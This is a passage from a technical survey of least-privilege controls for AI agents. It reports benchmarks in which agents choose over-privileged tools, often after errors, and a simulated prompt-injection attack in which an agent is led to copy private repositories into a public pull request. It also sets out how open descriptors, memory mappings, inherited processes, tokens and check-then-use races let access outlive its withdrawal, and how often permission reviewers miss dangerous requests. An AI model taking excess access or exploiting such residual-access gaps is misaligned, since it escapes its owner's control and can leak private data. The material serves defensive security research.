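For ordinary software, an established method called sandbox mining uses a tool to monitor a program as it runs and turn the observed accesses into a policy. But recording the access an agent uses is a poor guide to what it needs, because an agent often uses more access than its task requires.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues cite the benchmark in proposing elastic least privilege. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are standard, and three have more power, for example because they use administrator rights or skip a safety check. Two language models checked that each tool could complete the task, and human reviewers removed scenarios in which a standard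 tool was not enough or the difference in power was unclear.

The standard tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before it has tried all the standard ones.

The rate of choosing a powerful tool exceeded 30 percent for six of the 11 models. It was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this choice more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

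Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One such method cut the harmfulness score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9 to 6.7 percent on a separate test, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed directly at these choices worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. The first call to each standard tool failed and a second call succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 again had low rates of over-privileged tool selection, at 1.5 and 5.7 percent. But the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from the published 55.9 percent to 12.9 percent, so the exact figures seem to depend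 heavily on how researchers run the test.

The rerun also showed that the original measure misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. An agent that tries each standard tool once and then uses a powerful one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a retry would have worked. The model Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18 percent by the original measure but used a powerful tool in 87.3 percent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after three errors and reported them, so it rarely took excess access but completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks.

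Parkinson and colleagues then labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. This tests part of the idea behind elastic least privilege, which relies on models responding to the cost of access, although the test did not enforce a budget. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, the agent mainly tried the standard tools first and used a powerful one later. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege had a larger effect, raising the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

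Several of these models are no longer among the strongest. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them how much privilege each option carried. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* describes the over-privilege in that test as substantial.

These results give some support to fixed grants. In every ToolPrivBench scenario, the agent could have finished even if an owner had left out the three powerful tools. But Yang and colleagues designed the scenarios that way, so the results do not show how often a short list of tools is enough in real work. They do show that an agent's request for more access is weak evidence of need, particularly when it follows an error.

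### Three classes of task

The disagreement becomes narrower if one separates tasks by when their needs become clear.

Some requests show in advance which capabilities the agent will need. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, an agent commenting on a GitLab issue needs only a short, fixed list of capabilities.

For other tasks, someone can list all the permissions a stage needs once the previous stage is complete. In the Slack invitation task, for example, the remaining permissions are clear after the agent has read Bob's message. The same is true of installing known packages and then running tests. An owner can use a fixed list for each stage and either start a new sandbox or narrow the grant between stages.

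Investigating the crashing service is exploratory, so each finding can create a need that nobody could have listed beforehand. The owner then has to accept a long list of grants, approve requests during the run, or restart with a revised list.

A task's predictability also depends on how precisely the owner writes the grants. The debugging task becomes predictable if she lets the agent read every log on the machine, and the sales task becomes less predictable if she grants access only to individual web addresses. Anyone estimating how many tasks are predictable therefore has to state how much unneeded access the grants allow.

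### Measuring the shares

Neither Noyan's test nor ToolPrivBench measures how common each class is. An experiment could do so by counting legitimate requests outside the initial grant, in five steps:

1. Researchers collect real tasks and sort them by type, such as updating packages, summarising reports or finding the cause of a crash.
2. A person or a classifier writes the initial grant for each task without seeing a run, and the researchers measure how much access it contains.
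3. They test each sandbox before the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under operating-system restrictions, does this by checking that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones succeed. A sandbox that fails the check is discarded, so its faults don't count against the agent.
4. The agent works on a copy of the system with invented data. When it attempts something outside the grant, the supervisor records the attempt and then allows it. If the supervisor refused, the run might stop there and later needs would never appear.
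5. The researchers decide which attempts were legitimate.

The last step is the hardest, because ToolPrivBench shows that agents seek access they don't need. *Aletheia* (2026) suggests a way to identify such access. It takes the permissions that coding projects request for agents, removes them one at a time, and checks whether the agent still completes the task. Researchers could do the same with each recorded attempt, repeating the runs because a model may not make the same choices twice. If the agent succeeds just as often without a permission, the task didn't need it. Reviewers would also have to confirm that the access served the user's purpose.

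For each type of task c, the result would be

q(c) = runs with at least one legitimate request outside the initial grant ÷ all runs

The researchers would calculate this rate, q, twice for each type of task, once with a single list for the whole task and once with a new list at the start of each stage. If q is close to zero with a single list, that type of task is predictable. If q is close to zero only with a new list for each stage, the type is predictable by stage. If q stays high either way, the type is exploratory.

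Studies that measure how often agents need access they weren't granted at the start would also have to report how much unneeded access they were granted, since an owner who grants everything gets a rate of zero. The mix of tasks also has to match the work that people give to agents. A sample of mostly short office requests would favour fixed lists, and a sample of production failures would favour granting access during the run.

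## What remains in force after a running agent's access is changed

A supervisor that grants access for one step has to take it back afterwards. In the debugging task, the supervisor lets the agent read the production log in the third step and withdraws that permission before the fourth. The withdrawal changes the rule that the kernel or a remote service applies to later requests. The agent still has what earlier requests produced, called its residual access, which can include an open file, a network connection or text in the model's context.

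How much access an agent keeps after a change depends mainly on when the system checks permission. Linux checks the right to read a file when a program opens it, and Landlock checks the right to reach a TCP port when a program connects. A later rule therefore has no effect on a file or connection the program already has open. Other checks happen at every use. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the mechanism's user manual, describes a new type of rule for Linux capabilities, the units of root's power. The kernel applies the rule each time a process tries to use a capability, however the process obtained that capability. The capability still appears when the process lists its own privileges, but any attempt to use it fails.

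### Open files and mapped memory

Landlock rules don't apply to files that a process opened before it adopted them. Suppose a log-analysis program starts with access to the log directory and the source directory, then applies a second Landlock layer that lists only the source directory:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The program opens `error.log` for reading | The kernel returns descriptor 5 |
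| 10 s | It reads the first lines through descriptor 5 | Succeeds |
| 20 s | It applies the second layer | Access to the log's path ends |
| 21 s | It tries to open `error.log` again | Permission denied |
| 22 s | It reads more lines through descriptor 5 | Succeeds |
| 30 s | The service adds a line to the log | |
| 31 s | The program reads the new line through descriptor 5 | Succeeds |
| 40 s | It passes a copy of the descriptor to another process | Succeeds |
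| 50 s | It closes descriptor 5 | The other process can still read the log |

The service wrote the new line ten seconds after the withdrawal, so the old descriptor gives the program access to data written after the withdrawal as well as before it. The program can read new entries this way until the service starts a new log file, which the program cannot open. Deleting the old file wouldn't end this access, because the kernel keeps a deleted file's contents until the last process using it closes it.

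The copy still works at 50 seconds because of the kernel's design. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that Landlock attaches rights to a descriptor when a program opens the file, and that they stay attached when another process receives it. This is meant to stop a sandboxed program from gaining access through a more powerful helper. For instance, a program that may write to a file but not shorten it cannot pass its descriptor to an unrestricted process and have that process shorten the file. But the same rule means that each copy of a descriptor has to be closed separately.

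Wang's proposal for editable Landlock rules would let a supervisor remove a directory from a running process's permissions, but the process could apparently still read files it already had open. He left undecided whether the kernel should recheck two lesser rights, shortening a file and sending commands to a device, each time a program uses them, though his prototype partly does this.

A seccomp filter runs on every system call, including reads from a file that is already open. A filter added later could block all reads, though few programs could keep running. It could also block reads from a single descriptor, such as 5, because the descriptor number is one of the raw arguments it receives. But the program may already have copied the descriptor to another number, or may read the file with a different system call.

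Neither mechanism controls reads from a file that is already mapped into memory. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory and then read the contents as it would any other data. These reads require no system call, so no filter runs, and none of Landlock's file rights covers them. The mapping remains after the program closes the file descriptor and ends only when the program removes it or exits.

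If a supervisor gave the agent the descriptor, the agent's copy stays open after the supervisor closes its own. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the reference page for forwarding system calls to a supervisor, describes one way for the supervisor to install a descriptor in the agent's process. If the descriptor number is already in use, the kernel closes the old descriptor. In principle, a supervisor could use this to replace the agent's descriptor for the log with one for an empty file. It could do so only while the process was waiting for an answer to a forwarded call, and copies under other numbers would remain open.

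Two smaller kinds of access can also remain under Landlock. A program started from a terminal usually inherits descriptors for that terminal, and Landlock's limits on device commands don't apply to them. On older Linux systems, a program could use such a descriptor to control other processes on the same terminal, so Salaün recommends closing or reopening it. Landlock also cannot yet restrict some operations on file names, including the call that reports a file's size and modification time, so a process that can no longer open a log may still be able to see when it changes.

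### Connections that are already open

Landlock's TCP rules cover binding to a local port and connecting to a remote one, but not sending data over an existing connection. An agent that connected to the package server before losing network access can therefore keep using that connection. Salaün's manual explicitly describes the same behavior for abstract Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same computer. A restriction applied after a socket is connected blocks new connections to programs outside the sandbox, but the program can still send data through that socket.

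Newer versions of Landlock can also restrict UDP, which sends individual messages without first setting up a connection. The rules apply when a program sets a socket's default destination or names a destination in a message. A program that set a default destination before the rules took effect can therefore probably keep sending to it.

A seccomp filter that blocks `connect` leaves the same gap. To stop a program from sending data over an existing connection, the filter would have to block every call that can send data, including `write`, which programs also use for ordinary files. Wang and Zheng's list of the calls that Sandlock's supervisor intercepts includes `connect` and the calls whose names begin with "send", but not `read` or `write`. So if the owner's function cuts network access by emptying the list of permitted addresses, a running program can probably still write to a connection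 it already has.

A proxy outside the sandbox can close existing connections when the owner edits its list of allowed sites, because all the agent's traffic passes through it. It does this only if its developers included that step. A proxy that checks destinations only when a connection opens will keep carrying requests over that connection after the owner removes the site from the list.

### Children and threads that started earlier

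According to the Linux kernel documentation, child processes inherit their parent's seccomp filters. If the parent later adds a new filter or Landlock layer, children that are already running keep their earlier, looser limits.

Threads cause a similar problem within a single process, which is why seccomp has an option to restrict them all at once. According to the developer's note for that change to the Linux kernel, libraries may start threads early in a program's life, and the program then had difficulty restricting them further. The eighth version of Landlock's interface added a similar option, which replaces the rules on every thread in one step. Restricting only one thread achieves little because threads share memory. An unrestricted thread could read the log and put the text where the restricted one can read it.

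Neither option affects other processes. If the agent starts a background program that watches the log, and the agent's software then removes later commands' access to the log, that program keeps reading it. It can pass new lines to those commands through a pipe or a file in the source directory.

Landlock blocks some of the ways a restricted process can affect processes outside its sandbox. A restricted process cannot use the kernel's debugging interface to control a process that has more access. An owner can also forbid it to signal processes outside its sandbox or open new connections to their Unix sockets. Landlock has no similar rule for pipes.

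### Tokens and text

An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. Landlock can prevent a process from opening the file where the token is stored, and a network rule can block the route to the service, but neither invalidates the token. If the agent has sent it to someone else, only the service or the token's issuer can stop that person from using it.

If a 20-minute lease ends but the agent keeps one of GitHub's one-hour tokens, it could have up to 40 more minutes of access. Cancelling a token early works quickly only if the service checks for cancelled tokens, because a service that checks only the expiry time will accept the token until it expires. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that tool servers, the programs that carry out an agent's requests to outside services, may keep tokens of their own.

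None of these mechanisms affects text already in the model's context. The agent can still copy lines from the log into a source file, or follow an attacker's instructions from the log in the next step, when it may have different permissions.

### Completing a withdrawal

To withdraw the production log completely, the developer or her software has to do the following:

1. Block new access to the log, so that no process can reopen it during the remaining steps.
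2. End every process that could have opened the log or received a descriptor for it, including background programs. The kernel then releases their descriptors, mappings and connections.
3. Close any copies that helpers outside the sandbox received from those processes.
4. Close the agent's remaining connections at the proxy.
5. Cancel the tokens the agent held, as well as any it may have read in the log.
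6. Delete files in which the agent saved parts of the log, including notes it keeps between sessions.
7. Discard the model's context.

Ending processes is usually easier than closing individual descriptors, because the owner doesn't have to know how many copies of a descriptor exist. An agent's software can end processes between commands without losing the agent's work. The last step, however, ends the agent session, so once an agent has read the log, access can't be fully withdrawn without a restart.

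### Races between checking and using

Withdrawal can also fail at the first step if the supervisor checks one thing and the kernel then does another. Suppose the supervisor has removed the log from its list but still lets the agent open source files. A process with two threads can exploit the time between the check and the opening:

1. Thread A asks to open `src/main.c`. The kernel pauses A and notifies the supervisor.
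2. The supervisor reads the file name from the process's memory and finds it on the list.
3. Thread B, which the kernel has not paused, replaces the name in memory with the log's path.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel reads the name again and opens the log.

The reference page for this mechanism, *seccomp_unotify.2*, therefore includes a warning that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after Jann Horn of Google raised the issue. The kernel's developers intended the mechanism to let a more privileged supervisor perform operations that a container cannot, such as attaching a disk. A supervisor should let a call continue only if another rule would stop any harmful version of it. In the example, exploiting the race would achieve nothing if a Landlock layer also denied access to the log.

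The warning applies to a supervisor that relies on the notification alone. A supervisor that opens the file itself avoids this race but must still handle three related problems that the Linux man-pages describe.

While a supervisor handles a notification, the waiting thread may end, and Linux may give its identification number to a thread in another program. If the supervisor then opens the memory for that number, it will read the wrong program's data. Each notification has a unique value, which the supervisor can use after opening the memory to confirm that the original call is still waiting.

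A signal, the kernel's way of interrupting a process, can also make a thread abandon its call. The thread may then reuse the memory that held the file name, and the supervisor may mistake the new contents for the name. After reading the name, the supervisor therefore has to check again that the thread is still waiting before acting on it. Writing into the process's memory is never safe, because the thread may stop waiting after the check but before the write.

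The third problem directly creates residual access. If a signal cancels the call after the supervisor installs a descriptor but before it replies, the process keeps an open file that neither side may be tracking. Since Linux 5.14, a supervisor can prevent this by installing the descriptor and completing the call in a single operation.

A process that is allowed to add seccomp filters can hide calls from the supervisor by adding a filter that denies them, since a denial takes priority over forwarding. The kernel doesn't carry out the denied calls, so this is mainly a problem for a supervisor that relies on a full record of what the process attempted.

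Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to avoid these races. For network calls, the supervisor copies the destination, and the message where necessary, and checks the copy. It then performs the operation itself, using the program's socket and the checked copy. Each time it reads the program's memory, it also confirms that the original call is still waiting.

For execve, Sandlock freezes every other thread and process that could change the memory holding the arguments. Copying the arguments is not enough, because the new program has to start inside the agent's own process and the kernel will read them from there. Sandlock finds the threads and processes through the kernel's process list and stops them with the debugging interface. It also tracks the creation of new processes so that it doesn't miss one that has just started. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock could start about 1,900 confined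 processes a second with this tracking and roughly 30 percent more without it.

Sandlock refuses the call if the system's settings prevent it from freezing the other processes. Refusing can break a harmless program, but continuing without the freeze would mean approving arguments that might change.

Sandlock avoids two other races by deciding earlier. Landlock enforces Sandlock's file path rules in the kernel, so the owner's function never has to approve a path it read from the program's memory. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the address. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled a permitted name could point it to a different address after the check.

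These measures make each decision apply to the operation that follows. They have no effect on descriptors and connections from earlier decisions.

### Why private data still counts after the grant ends

Since no rule can remove what an agent has read, Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege keeps a record of it. The record covers the three properties that the scheme's ceiling forbids an agent to combine: untrusted input (U), sensitive data (S) and an outside channel (X). At time t, the record is

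Π(t) = all the properties of every permission held since the session began

The issuer checks each request against the properties recorded in Π and never removes a property during a session. The agent cannot clear this record by asking for a new session, because only a new task from the owner can start one. Any agents it launches share the same record.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack. The user owns 48 private repositories and contributes to a public one, D. An attacker has posted an issue in D with instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it through a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read.

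| Minute | Event | Issuer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The agent reads D's issues, including the attacker's | Within its baseline |
| 92–99 | It asks to read one private repository each minute | Grants eight requests |
| 96 | It asks to open a pull request on D | Refuses |
| 100 | It asks for a ninth private repository | Refers the request to the owner, as the budget cannot cover it |
| Just after 110 | The budget runs out | Withdraws access to all eight repositories |
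| 125 | The agent asks again to open a pull request | Refuses |

The agent has U from the public issues and S from the private code, so at minute 96 the pull request would add the third property, X. By minute 125, the agent can no longer read any private repository, but it may still have the private code in its context, and the pull request would publish that code. The issuer needs the record to refuse this second time, because if it checked only current permissions, it would find U and allow the agent to add X.

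The budget limited the agent to eight repositories but did not prevent the leak, because the agent could read each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the code. Like the build-repair example, this is only a simulation, and it shows that the rule gives the intended answer when every permission has the right label.

The record is a rough substitute for tracking where information goes. It counts private data as soon as the agent has permission to read it, even if the agent never reads it. It misses data that the agent passes to an unrelated program, which has its own record. It also relies on the context, saved memory and caches all disappearing at the end of the session.

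These limits can also hinder legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code to a public repository, which needs all three properties. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted program has to prepare a cleaned version for a separate session. A new session isn't enough if it needs the same three properties.

The developer's debugging task would have this difficulty. Its first step uses a network connection to install packages written by strangers, which gives the session U and X if the package server counts as an outside channel. The issuer would then refuse access to the log in the third step. If the owner installed the packages before the session began, the agent could read the log but could not download the missing package in the fifth step.

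### The delay before a withdrawal takes effect

Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees allow for a revocation delay, ε, which is the longest a permission can keep working after the issuer decides to withdraw it. The delay arises because the withdrawal takes time to reach every system, a program may have cached a token, and a request already in progress will finish under the old permission. Without new grants, the agent is therefore guaranteed to be back to its baseline only after its longest remaining lease plus ε. If its budget runs out, it is back within ε.

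The limit on how much access a budget can buy also has to allow for the delay. If the agent holds permissions with weights w₁ to wₙ when the issuer withdraws them, the extra exposure is at most

ε × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In the simulated attack, the agent loses eight read permissions, each with a weight of 1. A one-minute delay would let it read all eight repositories for a minute longer, or eight repository-minutes. Parkinson and colleagues give no figure for ε and say that measuring it would require a prototype.

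The refusal at minute 125 would stand even if an old token worked for another minute after minute 110, because the issuer still counts the private data against the session. A slow withdrawal gives a misled agent more time to read, but it doesn't let the agent obtain the forbidden combination.

This reasoning assumes that ε has an upper limit, but for an open descriptor or a memory mapping there is no limit while the process keeps running. An owner who wants a similar guarantee for files in a sandbox has to end the process that holds them, or never give it a descriptor.

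### Designs that leave less behind

Withdrawing a grant limits what an agent can reach in future, but it cannot undo a disclosure. Three designs make a withdrawal more complete.

In the first, each command runs in a short-lived process with its own grants. Coding agents and Sandlock's stages already allow this. The process's descriptors, mappings and connections end when it does, but the agent's software also has to end any background child processes. The command's output remains in the context.

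The second option is for the supervisor to search the log itself, so that the agent never has a descriptor. Withdrawing access then takes effect from the next request, and the agent has read less of the log by that point.

A third approach keeps credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy can check each request and then add the token, so the agent has no token to cache or pass on. The owner withdraws access by changing the proxy's rules. Requests the proxy has already forwarded may still finish, and the proxy becomes a more attractive target to attackers because it holds the credentials.

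None of these stops the agent from disclosing what it has legitimately received, but delaying its output could help. Sandlock can hold a program's file changes in a separate area and discard them if the owner rejects the result, but network requests still leave immediately. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the owner accepts the stage, which would let her prevent a disclosure. They have not built this, and it would not suit requests whose answers the program needs to continue.

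The owner can sometimes make information useless after it has been disclosed. If the agent read an access token in the production log, she can cancel the token and issue another, but she cannot do the same for a customer's name and address.

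## How well requests for more access are judged

Because a supervisor cannot undo a disclosure, the safety of widening an agent's access depends heavily on the decision to permit it. The judge may be a person who answers a prompt during the run, an automatic reviewer (usually a second language model), or a rule the owner set in advance. A judge can err by approving a harmful request, called a miss, or by refusing a harmless one, called a false alarm.

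### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Papers on agent security often repeat that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article that gives no sample size or time period. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97 percent.

Neither figure proves that users are careless, because nobody knows what share of the requests deserved approval. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect judge would approve the other 990, or 99 percent. A judge who approves 930, or 93 percent, may have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, or may have approved all 10 and refused 70 harmless ones.

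Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this gap as evidence that users approve requests reflexively. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the gap is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with Anthropic's interpretation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not describe their own habits accurately, and these answers don't show how many harmful requests were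 approved.

In the survey, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, but reading a production log is how the debugging agent would obtain private data. The survey also found that 82.2 percent were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. That makes sense for actions inside a sandbox, but granting a request to widen the sandbox weakens the isolation the user is relying on.

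### People tested on requests with known answers

To measure how often people approve harmful requests, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

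This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that did better in the study. The study also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

People did better in an experiment with fewer prompts and plainer wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day had 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Each participant used one of three designs:

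| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

In the second design, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones. The participants approved 46 percent of the overreach. Referring a harmful action to a person stops it only if that person rejects it.

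Yan's study also counts as overreach some actions that many users would welcome. In every design, more than 80 percent of participants who saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The scripted day had no real consequences, and nearly two in five actions were overreach, probably far more than in ordinary use. Yan's study and Anthropic's differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether the wording, the number of prompts or the kind of harm explains why people caught 60 percent in one and 13.6 percent in the other.

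Research on Android phones had found similar weaknesses. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions Android listed before they installed an app, and only 3 percent of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones. When the participants saw examples of what the apps had accessed, about 80 percent wanted to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

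### What automatic reviewers see and miss

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model called the classifier judges requests for more access in place of a person. Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

Routine operations, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For the rest, Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the commands it wants to run. The software removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, and the output of earlier commands, which is where an attacker's text usually enters. As a result, the classifier may lack the context needed to judge requests made during exploratory work. If the debugging agent asked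 for the production log, the classifier would receive the developer's request to fix the crash and the command that opens the log, but not the test results that made the log relevant.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

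| Test set | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that asks for too much, but also the least certain. It rests on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

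The results depend heavily on how clearly the user has stated the limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions that changed something. It allowed 70.3 percent of the reviewed actions that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. Counting the actions that it let through without review, auto mode allowed 81 percent of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's results, because the workloads differ. A request that arises halfway through a task may well resemble their prompts, since the user could not have said anything about a need she didn't know of.

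Anthropic has since changed the classifier in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier now gets more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and this was the main change. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks that Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

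The available comparison for OpenAI's Codex comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions to the agent hidden in outside content. Attacks succeeded in 5.83 percent of runs with Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03 percent with its Full Access mode. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without it was only 0.09 percent, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. These rates are for the whole agent and don't measure how often either reviewer missed an attack. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

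### Rules fixed in advance

Fatigue and persuasive explanations don't affect a rule's decisions, so the thousandth request gets the same answer as the first. Rules work best when they depend on location. For example, the kernel can check whether a file is under `/var/log/myservice`, but not whether a line in that file contains a customer's password.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in ordinary language in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could express 16.6 percent of these rules, and checks by human annotators suggest the true share is lower. The controls match commands, file paths and web domains, so they cannot express a rule such as "never commit secrets," which depends on the content being committed.

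Some systems use a model to decide which rule applies, which brings back the possibility of error. Yan also built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on a whole category, the program let through 14 percent of the tools in that category and blocked 4 percent of the others.

Owners also write rules that are too broad or that put off the decision. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another scripting language, which in practice permits almost anything. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, 133 did so because the participant had chosen "ask" and then approved the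 action.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that does not rely on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. The paper also examines five commercial agents, which tended to either prompt users frequently or use an automatic reviewer whose workings users could barely see or control.

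### A thousand requests

The effect of both error rates is easiest to see with numbers. Let N be the number of requests, H the number of harmful ones, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

harmful approvals = H × m

harmless refusals = (N − H) × f

Suppose N is 1,000 and H is 10. These numbers are made up for illustration, but the error rates in the table come from the tests of auto mode. The first two rows combine rates from different test sets.

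| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 4 |
| Both stages, ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% | 7.0 | 316 |

Because harmless requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones, a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the number of refusals. If every refusal interrupted the user, the first stage alone would interrupt her about 93 times, only nine of them for harmful requests. The two stages together would interrupt her 12 times, about eight of them for harmful requests. Adding the second stage saves 81 interruptions but lets through one more harmful request on average.

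A person who judges every request is interrupted 1,000 times. If she missed harmful requests at the same rate as the paid testers, 86.4 percent, she would approve an average of 8.6 of the ten harmful requests.

Referring the reviewer's refusals to a person can let through many of the harmful requests it stopped. Of every 10 harmful requests, the two-stage reviewer refuses 8.3 and approves 1.7. If a person then approved 46 percent of the refused requests, as Yan's participants did, another 3.8 would go through, for a total of 5.5. Auto mode mostly avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer method. It prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

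The calculation counts all harmful approvals equally, but approving one search of the log exposes far less than approving a retry outside the sandbox. An owner who expects requests to be judged poorly can therefore reduce the damage by having each request cover less access, although there will then be more requests.

### What the request should show

A person or a model can judge a request only from what it displays, and a command often doesn't make clear what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, means approving whatever that script contains. In another 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used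 to estimate how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

One remedy is to describe the request using records that the agent cannot write to. *Enhance the sandboxer example to support landlock-supervise* (Wang, 2025), a Landlock demonstration, does this for files. The kernel sends the supervisor the kind of access requested and an open descriptor for the file or directory. The supervisor looks up the path from the descriptor and gets the program's name and location from the kernel's process records. For the debugging agent, the prompt would show the name `grep`, the program's location, and a request to read `/var/log/myservice/error.log`. A process can change its own short name, so the location is more reliable.

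Such a prompt shows what access the program is requesting but not why. The agent could explain the reason, but its explanation may repeat what an attacker told it. Anthropic compared versions of its classifier and found that the classifier was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions when it was also given the agents' messages and command output. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest violations but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Giving the classifier both the actions and the user's messages was the best compromise. The classifier is a model, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people.

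Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should also depend on where the idea for an action came from. If an outsider's text in the log has led the agent to ask for the customer database, the prompt could show that the agent made the request after reading a file that outsiders can write to.

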